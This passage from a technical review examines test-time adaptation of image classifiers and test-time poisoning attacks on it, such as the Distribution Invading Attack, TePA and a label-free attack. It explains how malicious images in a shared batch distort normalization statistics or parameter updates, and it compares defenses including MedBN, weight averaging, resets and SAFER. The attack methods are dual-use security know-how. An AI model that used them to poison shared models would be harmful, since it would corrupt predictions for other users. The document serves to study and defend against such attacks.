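PTA appears to do much better on natural shifts, where CLIP starts from a higher accuracy. It averaged 64.5% over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches, compared with 57.2% for CLIP. Some of that difference may come from better wording of the texts rather than from adaptation. On ten other datasets, ranging from flowers to satellite images, better wording alone raised unadapted CLIP's average from 63.6% to 65.6%, and PTA with the same wording reached 69.4%. Recomputing statistics showed the reverse pattern, helping most with corruptions and least with natural shifts. A method's ImageNet-C results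 are therefore a poor guide to whether it is worth using with a model like CLIP.

PTA also depends less on the order of the images than recomputed batch statistics do, which similar sorting had ruined. When Huang and colleagues sorted the stream by class and used more cautious settings, PTA averaged 67.5% over the ten datasets, still above the 65.1% of unadapted CLIP in that test. PTA does not normalize over a batch, so a run of similar images mostly refines the prototype of their class.

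## The Distribution Invading Attack: malicious images in a shared batch

The streams in the earlier tests could be long, mixed or badly ordered, but they contained no images designed to mislead the model. Wu and colleagues carried out test-time poisoning with their Distribution Invading Attack, which adds a few malicious images to a batch of benign ones from other users.

### From adaptation to a security problem

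The argument starts from the reason adaptation works:

1. Adaptation improves a prediction because the other images reveal something about the current one, such as the fog or noise they share.
2. A method that uses this information makes each prediction depend on other images.
3. Anyone who supplies some of those images can therefore affect the predictions for other users.

The argument does not apply to a frozen model, because its prediction for one image does not depend on the others. For a model that adapts, the evidence for the first premise is strong. When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions, recomputing the statistics lost almost all its benefit, so the benefit must have come from what the images had in common. The second premise follows directly, but how much an attacker can achieve remains uncertain. A few images among 200 might move the statistics too little to change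 any label, or might change labels only at random. The malicious images must also reach the same copy of the model as the victim's image. A service that adapted a separate copy for each user would confine the damage to the attacker's own results, but each copy would have fewer images to learn from.

### Two routes from one user's images to another's

Malicious images alter the batch normalization statistics, which affects predictions immediately but only for that batch, unless the method keeps a running average. They also influence the parameter updates, which persist into later batches. Tent normally predicts before it takes its gradient step, but Wu and colleagues ran the step first, so in their tests an update could also affect the current batch.

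Simple arithmetic shows how the statistics do their damage. Suppose that each of 200 images contributes one value to a channel. The 190 benign values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so without an attack, normalization would leave a benign value of 1 unchanged. The attacker's 10 images each produce a value of 20:

mean = (190 × 0 + 10 × 20)/200 = 1

variance = (190 × 1 + 10 × 400)/200 − 1² = 19.95

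The benign value of 1 now becomes (1 − 1)/√19.95 = 0, a benign value of 2 becomes 0.22, and one of −1 becomes −0.45. The differences between benign images shrink to less than a quarter of their former size, so the next layer receives nearly the same value for each image. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) also traces a more recent attack to the mean and variance that all images in a batch share.

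An attacker chooses pixels and cannot set the values in a channel directly. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics of ResNet-50's 53 batch normalization layers with and without an attack, and found that they barely differed in most layers but differed sharply in the last few. In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) saw a similar pattern in a smaller network, where the features of malicious images lay close to those of benign ones in early layers and moved away in deeper layers.

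The design of the method and the network determines which routes are open:

| Setup | Can other users' images do harm through batch statistics? | Through parameter updates? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | No | No |
| Recomputed statistics only | Yes | No |
| Tent with batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Tent with group or layer normalization | No | Yes |
| Test-time training on single images, without resets | No | Yes |
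| MEMO, or test-time training with resets | No | No |

Choosing a network without batch normalization therefore blocks only the route that takes effect immediately. PTA and GAIN use neither route, but they average features over earlier images, so their predictions still depend on what other people submitted. Wu and colleagues warn that every method with this dependence carries a similar risk, though methods that use neither route would require a different attack.

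### What the attacker wants and knows

Wu and colleagues consider three aims for the attack. A targeted attack makes the model give one chosen image a particular wrong label. An indiscriminate attack raises the error on all benign images in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack changes the chosen image's label in the same way but keeps the other predictions accurate so that nobody notices.

Finding suitable images is a nested problem, because the attacker wants the images that do the most harm after adaptation, but the adapted model depends on which images the attacker submits. Most methods update the parameters by only one small step per batch, so Wu and colleagues ignored that update and considered only the statistics. Solving the full problem took about ten times as long, and the success rates mostly differed by less than a percentage point. With this shortcut, the attacker also doesn't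 need to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

The attack makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows the model's current parameters and can read the benign images in the batch before choosing the malicious ones. The indiscriminate attack also uses the correct labels of the benign images. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example of someone with this access. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, consider such access unrealistic for an ordinary cloud service.

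### Forcing a chosen label

Wu and colleagues tested six methods at severity 3 with batches of 200: recomputed statistics, Tent and four kinds of pseudo-label. Each batch was a separate trial with a randomly chosen benign image and a random wrong label. There were 375 trials on ImageNet-C, with a ResNet-50, and 750 on each CIFAR benchmark, with a ResNet-26. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods:

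| Benchmark | Malicious images per batch of 200 | Trials in which the target got the chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 57.9–80.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 92.8–99.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 26.1–46.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 71.6–93.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 99.9–100% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23.2–25.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 45.7–55.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 82.9–92.8% |

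On CIFAR-10-C, the model with recomputed statistics misclassified 10.7% of images without an attack. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, a given wrong label would come up by accident about 1% of the time. Ten malicious images raised this to about 26%, so the attacker can steer predictions toward a chosen label as well as disturb them.

The number of batch normalization layers may help explain why CIFAR-10-C required more malicious images. Wu and colleagues suspected that more layers give the attacker more opportunities. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, the attack on recomputed statistics succeeded in 79% of trials on a network with 16 such layers and in about 93% on networks with 25 and 28. With 10 malicious images, however, the network with 16 layers was the easiest to attack. Wu and colleagues limited their claim to attacks with enough malicious images,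 but results from three networks only weakly support even this narrower claim.

The share of malicious images in a batch seems to matter more than the size of the batch. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Park and colleagues kept the share at about 20% while varying the batch from 16 images, about three of them malicious, to 200. The attack's success rate stayed between 84% and 88%.

The model's updates during use weaken the attack a little, because the attacker's calculation omits them. When Wu and colleagues raised Tent's learning rate fivefold, the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C fell from 75.7% to 52.0% with five malicious images, but it remained 100% with 20. The higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on benign images by about four percentage points on average, which makes it a poor defense.

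Attacks also became more successful as the corruption became more severe. At severity 3, with five malicious images and recomputed statistics, attacks succeeded 48% of the time on images with altered brightness and 100% of the time on images with defocus blur, though each figure comes from only 25 trials. Models may therefore be easiest to attack under the conditions that give operators the strongest reason to adapt them.

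### Harming the whole batch

The indiscriminate attack did the following damage on ImageNet-C when the model recomputed its statistics:

| Malicious images per batch of 200 | Error on benign images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% |
| 5 | 57.4% |
| 10 | 67.2% |
| 20 | 79.0% |

Without an attack, all six methods gained more than 12 points over the unadapted model, which implies that the unadapted model's error was about 60% or higher. Five malicious images therefore canceled most of the benefit of adaptation, and 20 made the adapted model far less accurate than the unadapted one. With 20 malicious images, Tent's error rose from 45.5% to 75.0%. On CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images raised the error with recomputed statistics from 10.7% to 28.0%.

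To test whether the damage builds up, Park and colleagues placed malicious images in every batch instead of only one. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, Tent's error was 13.7% without an attack, 28.1% when one batch was attacked and about 31% when every batch was attacked. On ImageNet-C, attacking every batch made no real difference (72.4% compared with 72.8%). Lasting damage to the parameters added little in these tests, but Park and colleagues used the same shortcut as Wu and colleagues, and an attack designed around the parameter updates could do more.

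### Attacks that are hard to notice

In the main tests, a malicious image could be any valid picture, so an operator might notice a strange one. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested malicious images in which each pixel changed by at most 8/255 of its range, which is almost invisible. On ImageNet-C, 32 such images per batch still forced the chosen label nearly every time. In another test, they added simulated snow or fog, designed to serve the attack, to clean photographs and placed these among images with an ordinary version of the same corruption. With 20 of these malicious images, the attack succeeded 60% to 68% of the time for snow and 72% to 84% for fog.

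On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the stealthy attack forced the chosen label in more than 75% of trials while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by only about two percentage points. An operator who checked a sample of predictions by hand would probably miss the attack.

### Safeguards built for other purposes

Training for corruption robustness barely protects a model against this attack. On ImageNet-C, with 10 malicious images in the batch and recomputed statistics, the attack succeeded in 98.4% of trials against a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and 96.0% against one trained with DeepAugment, compared with 99.5% against the ordinary network.

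Filtering does not reliably help either. With 10 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded in 81.6% of trials against ETA and 98.7% against Tent. With 40 on CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded more often against ETA (89.9%) than against Tent (83.9%). ETA filters the images the model learns from, but still uses every image in the batch to compute the batch statistics.

Park and colleagues found that the malicious images are also hard to filter out, because the model tends to be confident about them. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. The malicious images also had small gradients, so a method such as SAR, which guards against large and noisy gradients, gives little protection.

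### Defending the statistics, and what it costs

Wu and colleagues first replaced the ordinary ResNet-50 with two adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet-C, this cut the targeted attack's success rate by about 80 points when the batch contained eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Without adaptation, these networks were about 10 points less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary one, but recomputing the statistics closed most of that gap. On CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate even with adaptation.

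Another defense mixes the batch statistics with those from training, as Schneider and colleagues did for small batches. Let w be the weight of the training statistics, from 0 (batch only) to 1 (training only). (One sentence in Wu and colleagues' paper reverses this, but their formula and appendices support this reading.) Accuracy on ImageNet-C began to fall only when w exceeded 0.6. At w = 0.6, attacks with 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time against the adversarially trained networks.

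Mixing weakens the attack but does not stop it. In the arithmetic example, suppose the training statistics are also a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With w = 0.6, the mixed mean is 0.4 and the mixed variance is 8.58, so the benign value of 1 becomes 0.2, which is better than 0 but still far from 1. Setting w = 1 would stop malicious images from affecting the normalization statistics, but it would also remove most of the reason to adapt, because accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 50 points when the methods that learn during use had only training statistics.

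Since the attack shifts the statistics mainly in the last few layers, Wu and colleagues also tried using only training statistics there. Doing this in the last 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points. Combined with mixing, it reduced the success rate of 20 malicious images against the ordinary ResNet-50 from 100% to about 50%. With 40 malicious images, the success rate fell by only about 20 points. The operator also has to choose the mixing weight and the number of layers without knowing the conditions in which the model will be used.

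### MedBN: replacing the mean with the median

Park and colleagues replaced the batch mean in each normalization layer with the median, the middle value in a sorted list. They proved that a single malicious value can shift the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half of all values are malicious.

However, MedBN still measures spread as the average squared distance from the center, and the proof does not cover the spread. If the benign values in the arithmetic example follow a bell curve, the median is about 0.07 instead of 1, but the variance is still about 20.8, so the benign value of 1 becomes 0.2, no better than with mixing. The example covers only one layer, though, and fixes the malicious value at 20. In a full network, protecting the early layers also limits how extreme the values become later. Park and colleagues found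 that both the center and the spread moved less in deep layers with MedBN than with ordinary batch normalization.

They compared defenses on ImageNet-C with 20 malicious images in each batch of 200. They tested at severity 5, so the figures are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. The table includes SoTTA, a 2023 method that filters out uncertain images, favors flat minima as SAR does, and keeps running averages of the statistics.

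| Method | Targeted success | Benign error under indiscriminate attack | Benign error without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics | 97.8% | 81.5% | 66.6% |
| With Wu and colleagues' mixing and layer defense | 32.2% | 77.3% | 66.6% |
| With running averages | 11.0% | 73.2% | 68.4% |
| With MedBN | 0.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Tent | 91.5% | 72.8% | 61.1% |
| Tent with MedBN | 0.4% | 68.0% | 68.4% |
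| SoTTA | 15.3% | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| SoTTA with MedBN | 0.8% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

MedBN almost eliminated targeted attacks in this test. It was less effective on CIFAR-10-C, where attacks with 40 malicious images against recomputed statistics still succeeded in 19.2% of trials, down from 83.9% without MedBN.

Without an attack, MedBN raised the error of recomputed statistics on CIFAR-10-C only from 14.9% to 15.2%, but it raised Tent's error on ImageNet-C by 7.3 points. Park and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for the first result but not the second. On ImageNet-C, Tent with MedBN did worse than recomputed statistics with no defense. Using medians for the spread as well raised error further, to 85.1% for recomputed statistics on ImageNet-C, above the roughly 82% that other studies report for an unadapted ResNet-50.

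Whether MedBN is worth using depends on the attack an operator expects. With recomputed statistics, it raises the error by 2.9 points on a batch without malicious images and lowers it by 11.7 points under an indiscriminate attack of this size, so it lowers the average error only if at least a fifth of the batches are under attack. With Tent, it raises the error by 7.3 points without an attack and lowers it by 4.8 points under one, so about three in five batches would have to be under attack. SoTTA without MedBN had a lower error than Tent with MedBN, both with and without an attack. MedBN is easier to justify when one forced label could do serious harm, since about 15% of targeted attacks still succeeded against SoTTA alone.

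Park and colleagues also tested an attack designed to get around MedBN by matching the median of the malicious images to that of the benign ones. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded against Tent with MedBN in only 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. But it was also much less successful against Tent with ordinary batch normalization (31.9% compared with 72.4%), so its low success rate against MedBN may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defense. An attack aimed at the spread, which MedBN protects less, might do better.

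## Poisoning by attackers with less access, and the defenses

The Distribution Invading Attack assumes an attacker who can read the model's current parameters and other people's images, which few outsiders could do. Later studies gave the attacker less access. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker with no view of the model. Su and colleagues let the attacker see only the original model, and *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) withholds the correct labels.

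| Study | What the attacker knows | Sees benign images? | When the poison arrives | Share of poison | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Current parameters; for some attacks, correct labels | Yes | In the victims' batch | Mostly 2.5–20% of the batch | No limit in the main tests |
| Cong and colleagues | The adaptation method, and images similar to the training data | No | Before the victims' images, or mixed in at random | From 10 images to the whole stream | 13% of its range in most tests |
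| Su and colleagues | The architecture, the original parameters, and the model's answers to the attacker's own images | No | In separate batches between the victims' | 50% of the stream (10% and 20% in one test) | 30% of its range |
| Rifat and colleagues | Current parameters, or only the original ones | Yes, but not their labels | In the victims' batch | Mostly 20% of the batch | 3% of its range |

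Poison that arrives before the victims' batch can do harm only through something the model keeps, such as updated parameters or a running average.

### Poison prepared in advance

Cong and colleagues developed a test-time poisoning attack, TePA, in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, uses it to prepare harmful images, and submits them to the target model without seeing its outputs. Cong and colleagues tested TePA on Tent, online test-time training, RPL (the pseudo-label method of Rusak and colleagues) and DUA. DUA keeps a running average of the normalization statistics and updates it from altered copies of one image at a time.

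In their best-known result, 10 poisoned images cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 using DUA from 76.20% to 41.83%. The test images were uncorrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, so adaptation had nothing to correct, and the frozen model was also 76.20% accurate.

The other methods needed more poison. On images with severe glass blur, the frozen model had 61.9% accuracy, and the model using test-time training had 30.9% after 50 poisoned images. Tent and RPL learn from batches of 200 images. Forty poisoned batches, or 8,000 images, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy in severe fog by 12.5 points with Tent and 7.7 points with RPL. A poisoned model can still be more accurate than a frozen one. On images with severely reduced contrast, poison lowered one RPL model's accuracy from 81.3% to 68.7%, but the frozen CIFAR-10 networks used with RPL scored at most 24.9%.

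Benign images gave little protection when they arrived before the poison, but helped much more when they arrived after it. With test-time training, 5,000 benign images raised accuracy on glass blur by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6. With DUA, accuracy on glass blur was 44.4% when 500 benign images were followed by 500 poisoned ones, and 66.2% when the poisoned images came first, compared with 58.1% for the frozen model. DUA's running average gives recent images the most weight, so the poison's influence fades as benign images arrive.

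Cong and colleagues acknowledge that models inevitably recover from their attack, but argue that even a temporary drop in performance could cause an accident. An attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep submitting images, which makes detection more likely.

### The objection that these tests overstate the risk

Su and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages:

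- A provider adapts the model on its own servers, so an outsider cannot read the current parameters.
- Users of an ordinary cloud service cannot see each other's images.
- Repeated queries from one user could trigger an alarm, so every query should count toward the attacker's budget.
- The attacker cannot submit all the poison before anyone else uses the model.

The first two points apply to Wu and colleagues. The last applies to Cong and colleagues but is only partly fair, because they also mixed poisoned and benign images at random. When a fifth of the inputs were poisoned, Tent lost 2.9 points on uncorrupted images and 11.6 on images with severely reduced contrast.

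Su and colleagues then designed an attack that follows their own rules. The attacker starts with a copy of the original model and keeps it similar to the live one by training it on the live model's answers to the attacker's own images. The attacker makes the poisoned images resemble ordinary ones in the network's internal features, so that their effect carries over to other people's images. One version of the attack makes the model very uncertain, which produces large updates in methods that minimize entropy. Another makes it confidently wrong, which gets past filters that reject uncertain predictions.

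Keeping the live parameters secret gave almost no protection, which weakens the first of the four objections. The strongest attack on Tent produced an error of 73.9% with the imitation model and 73.6% with the real parameters.

Under the same rules, the Distribution Invading Attack did little damage. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised Tent's error from 19.7% to 26.0% and EATA's from 18.0% to 18.9%. But the attacker had to use the original parameters and their own images in place of the victims'. The poison also arrived in separate batches, so the attack could not exploit shared normalization statistics, as it was designed to do. The result is good evidence that the attack does little to later batches, but little evidence about its effect on users whose images share a batch with the attacker's. Such sharing would often happen in a service that fills its batches with images as they arrive.

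Two other choices favored the attacker. The main tests poisoned half of the stream, and each pixel could change by up to 30% of its range, about ten times the limit Rifat and colleagues used. Su and colleagues point out that severe corruption makes such changes harder to see, but the changes would be much more visible in a clear photograph.

### Results at severity 5

The table gives the error on benign images, first without an attack and then under whichever of the tested attacks did the most damage. The poisoned batches were spread evenly through the stream.

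| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.8% | 46.2% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% → 73.9% | 60.3% → 92.1% | 63.5% → 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 47.3% | Not tested |
| SAR | 18.9% → 26.8% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 61.3% → 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% → 18.3% | 32.1% → 32.8% | 63.0% → 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% → 19.1% | 29.1% → 32.3% | 53.4% → 59.9% |

The operator could use the source model instead of adapting, and poison cannot affect that model. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent under attack made far more errors than the source model, so an operator who expected such an attack should leave the model frozen. On ImageNet-C, Tent still made fewer errors than the source model, though the attack cut its advantage from 18.6 points to 4.1. The increase in error alone would make both attacks look like reasons to stop adapting.

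However, the source model is very easy to outperform on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where it gets more than four in five images wrong. It would be more accurate under milder corruption, and the same amount of damage could then make adapting worse than not adapting. Average error is also a poor measure of an attack meant to mislabel only one particular image.

On CIFAR-100-C, Tent was worse than the source model even without an attack. The poison worsened a collapse that was already happening.

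The results also depend on how much of the stream is poisoned. With 10% of the CIFAR-10-C stream poisoned, Tent's error was 39.2%, still below the source model's. With 20% poisoned, Tent's error was 62.2%, while the highest errors were 28.3% for EATA and 21.3% for SAR. To make Tent worse than no adaptation in this test, an attacker would need to supply more than a tenth of all images, which could be difficult on a busy service.

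These results support the claim that the risk of poisoning is exaggerated for CoTTA and ROID, but not for Tent. CoTTA's error on CIFAR-10-C stayed below 19% when the poison was spread evenly and reached 20.9% when the attacker concentrated it in a short period. CoTTA averages its weights over time and ROID keeps mixing in its original weights, so a few bad batches have limited influence. However, resisting poison does not guarantee long-term stability, since CoTTA collapsed on the much longer CCC streams without any attacker.

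### An attack that needs no labels

Rifat and colleagues object to a different assumption, that the attacker knows the correct labels of the benign images. The indiscriminate form of the Distribution Invading Attack uses these labels, but even a malicious insider would not find them in the system. When the researchers replaced them with the model's own predictions, the attack lost most of its effect. They then designed an attack that needs no labels. It pushes the features of benign images away from the center of their predicted class and makes those features change as much as possible when the model adapts.

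The table shows the error on benign images when the model recomputed its statistics. Each batch of 200 contained 40 malicious images.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C (severity 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.0% | 51.4% | 43.8% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, correct labels | 34.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% |
| Distribution Invading Attack, predicted labels | 21.0% | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Label-free attack, current parameters | 38.9% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
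| Label-free attack, original parameters only | 36.0% | 60.2% | 49.0% |

The label-free attack was about as harmful as the original one, and more harmful on CIFAR-10-C. It lost only two to four points when the attacker knew just the model's original parameters, which again suggests that secrecy is a weak defense.

The missing labels may be less of an obstacle than Rifat and colleagues suggest. Their attack still assumes that the attacker can see the other images in the batch, which is a stronger assumption than knowing the labels, because a person who can see the images can label them. Predicted labels also made the original attack nearly useless on CIFAR-10-C, which is surprising because about 80% of those predictions were correct.

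On ImageNet-C, Rifat and colleagues' attack did much less damage than Wu and colleagues' attack, which raised the error by 31 points with half as many malicious images. Rifat and colleagues limited pixel changes, which may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different trained versions of ResNet-50. Rifat and colleagues do not report the unadapted model's error, so their results do not show whether adaptation was still worthwhile under attack.

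*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that makes the model mislabel only images with a chosen marker, while its other predictions look normal.

### Protecting the parameter updates

Su and colleagues added four safeguards to plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C. The first was a confidence threshold, which skips images whose prediction entropy is above 5% of the maximum. With ten classes, the model then learns only from predictions that are at least roughly 98% certain. The second was augmentation, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same prediction as the original. The third and fourth were CoTTA's averaged weights and its random restoration of individual weights, here with a probability of 1%.

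| Safeguards | Error, confident-mistake attack | Error, high-uncertainty attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaged weights | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Random restoration alone | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

With the first three safeguards, the error under attack was almost as low as Tent's 19.7% when not attacked. The threshold worked mainly against the high-uncertainty attack, as expected, because the other attack is designed to pass it. Random restoration helped on its own but gave no further benefit when combined with the other three.

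Su and colleagues call both augmentation and averaged weights very effective, but the table supports this better for augmentation. They added averaging after other safeguards had already prevented most of the damage, so the table does not show how well it works alone. They also do not report the error of these combinations without an attack. That error matters because a strict threshold could make the model learn too little from badly corrupted images, the ones that most need adaptation.

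None of these safeguards protects the normalization statistics of the current batch. Like Park and colleagues, Rifat and colleagues found malicious images hard to filter out, because their entropies and gradients were similar to those of benign images. MedBN was also largely ineffective, even though the attacker had prepared the images for an ordinary normalization layer. Park and colleagues reported better results for MedBN, but against a different attack.

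Starting from an adversarially trained model worked much better. On CIFAR-10-C, the label-free attack raised such a model's error only from 19.2% to 21.4% with recomputed statistics. But on CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained model had a 42.0% error even without an attack, compared with 31.3% for an ordinary model. Cong and colleagues found that adversarial training also stopped their attack on test-time training, but it lowered accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

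### Periodic resets

Restoring the whole model at intervals, as RDumb does, is an obvious defense against poison that builds up, but none of these three studies tested it. Su and colleagues tested only random restoration of individual weights. Rifat and colleagues argue that frequent resets would eliminate threats like TePA, but did not test this.

The earlier results suggest that the reset interval would be hard to choose. RDumb resets every 1,000 steps, and Cong and colleagues seriously damaged Tent with only 40 poisoned batches. An attacker could damage the model early in each interval, and it would stay impaired until benign images corrected it or the next reset. More frequent resets would shorten this period, but in Press and colleagues' tests they lowered accuracy even without an attacker. Resets also cannot prevent an attack that works through the statistics of the current batch, because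 it does its damage before any reset.

### SAFER: comparing several versions of each image

A more recent defense extends the idea of augmentation. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, introduce SAFER, which can be added to existing methods such as Tent. It works as follows:

1. It makes four randomly altered copies of each image. Every copy is smoothed or filtered in some way, which weakens the fine patterns that attackers add.
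2. It measures how well the internal features of the original and the copies agree across the batch.
3. It drops the version that agrees least with the others, which under attack is often the original.
4. It averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree. The model uses this average both as its answer and as its learning signal.

They did not use ImageNet-C. Their main comparison of defenses used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which the model is tested on a style it was not trained on. The attacker prepared the altered images on a separate model. These are the average accuracies:

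| Method | No attack | Half the images attacked | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER, simple average | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Tent with SAFER, full version | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

The gain over unprotected Tent is large, but these figures include the attacked images. They combine protection against evasion, where an attacker alters an image so that the model misclassifies it, with protection of other people's benign images. A rough calculation suggests that evasion accounts for most of the damage. If half the images had Tent's accuracy without an attack and half had its accuracy under full attack, the average would be 56.6%. The measured accuracy is 53.1%, only 3.5 points lower, so the attack seems to have done little harm to benign images. SAFER may still protect benign images,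 but this test is weak evidence of it.

Ordinary JPEG compression did nearly as well when half the images were attacked. This does not conflict with Cong and colleagues' finding that compression did not stop their attack on test-time training, because they allowed changes four times as large, on much smaller images, and measured the harm to other inputs.

SAFER has two main drawbacks. Processing five versions of each image takes about five times as much computation, and Tent alone was already too slow for the strictest time limits in *Tempora*. SAFER can also lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. On three of the four image styles in OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects, Tent with SAFER was less accurate than the frozen model. On real-world photographs, for example, it scored 68.6%, while the frozen model scored 73.8%.

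The protection also depends on the attacker not preparing for it. Koziak and Guo report that the defense collapses against an attack designed with the random alterations in mind. The augmentation that worked well for Su and colleagues might have the same weakness, because neither attack in that comparison was designed to get around it.

### Do strangers' images adapt the same model?

All of these attacks on other users require a model that adapts to images from more than one source. Cong and colleagues assume that many users update the same model at once, and Su and colleagues describe a cloud service. Neither group names a production service that works this way, nor do Rifat and colleagues.

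Cong and colleagues write that test-time adaptation is already used in autonomous driving and medical diagnosis, and that test-time training is widely used in the real world. But their reference for driving is the research paper that introduced DUA, and two of their references for test-time training are also research papers, one on reading comprehension and one on tracking objects in video. These papers show research interest but do not document a deployed service that strangers could poison. A company could run such a service without disclosing it, so the threat is plausible but undocumented in these studies.

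In many of the proposed uses, one organization supplies all the images, such as a cement plant with a camera over its conveyor belt or a hospital with its own scanner. An attacker would have to break into the system or change what the camera sees. These three studies tested only digital changes to images. Systems that pool images from many cameras are more exposed. If a surveillance system combined 53 cameras, one hacked camera would supply about 2% of each batch, slightly less than the smallest share in Wu and colleagues' main tests. In those tests, the smallest share was enough for most targeted attacks on ImageNet-C to succeed when the attacker had full access to the model.

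Harm can also spread between devices that never share images. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) showed that when devices adapt separately and a server combines their updates, poisoned devices can lower the accuracy of the others.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical and safety uses. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable safeguards. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior by exploiting weaknesses. The Act originally applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028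 for AI built into regulated products, so the dates in force may have changed.
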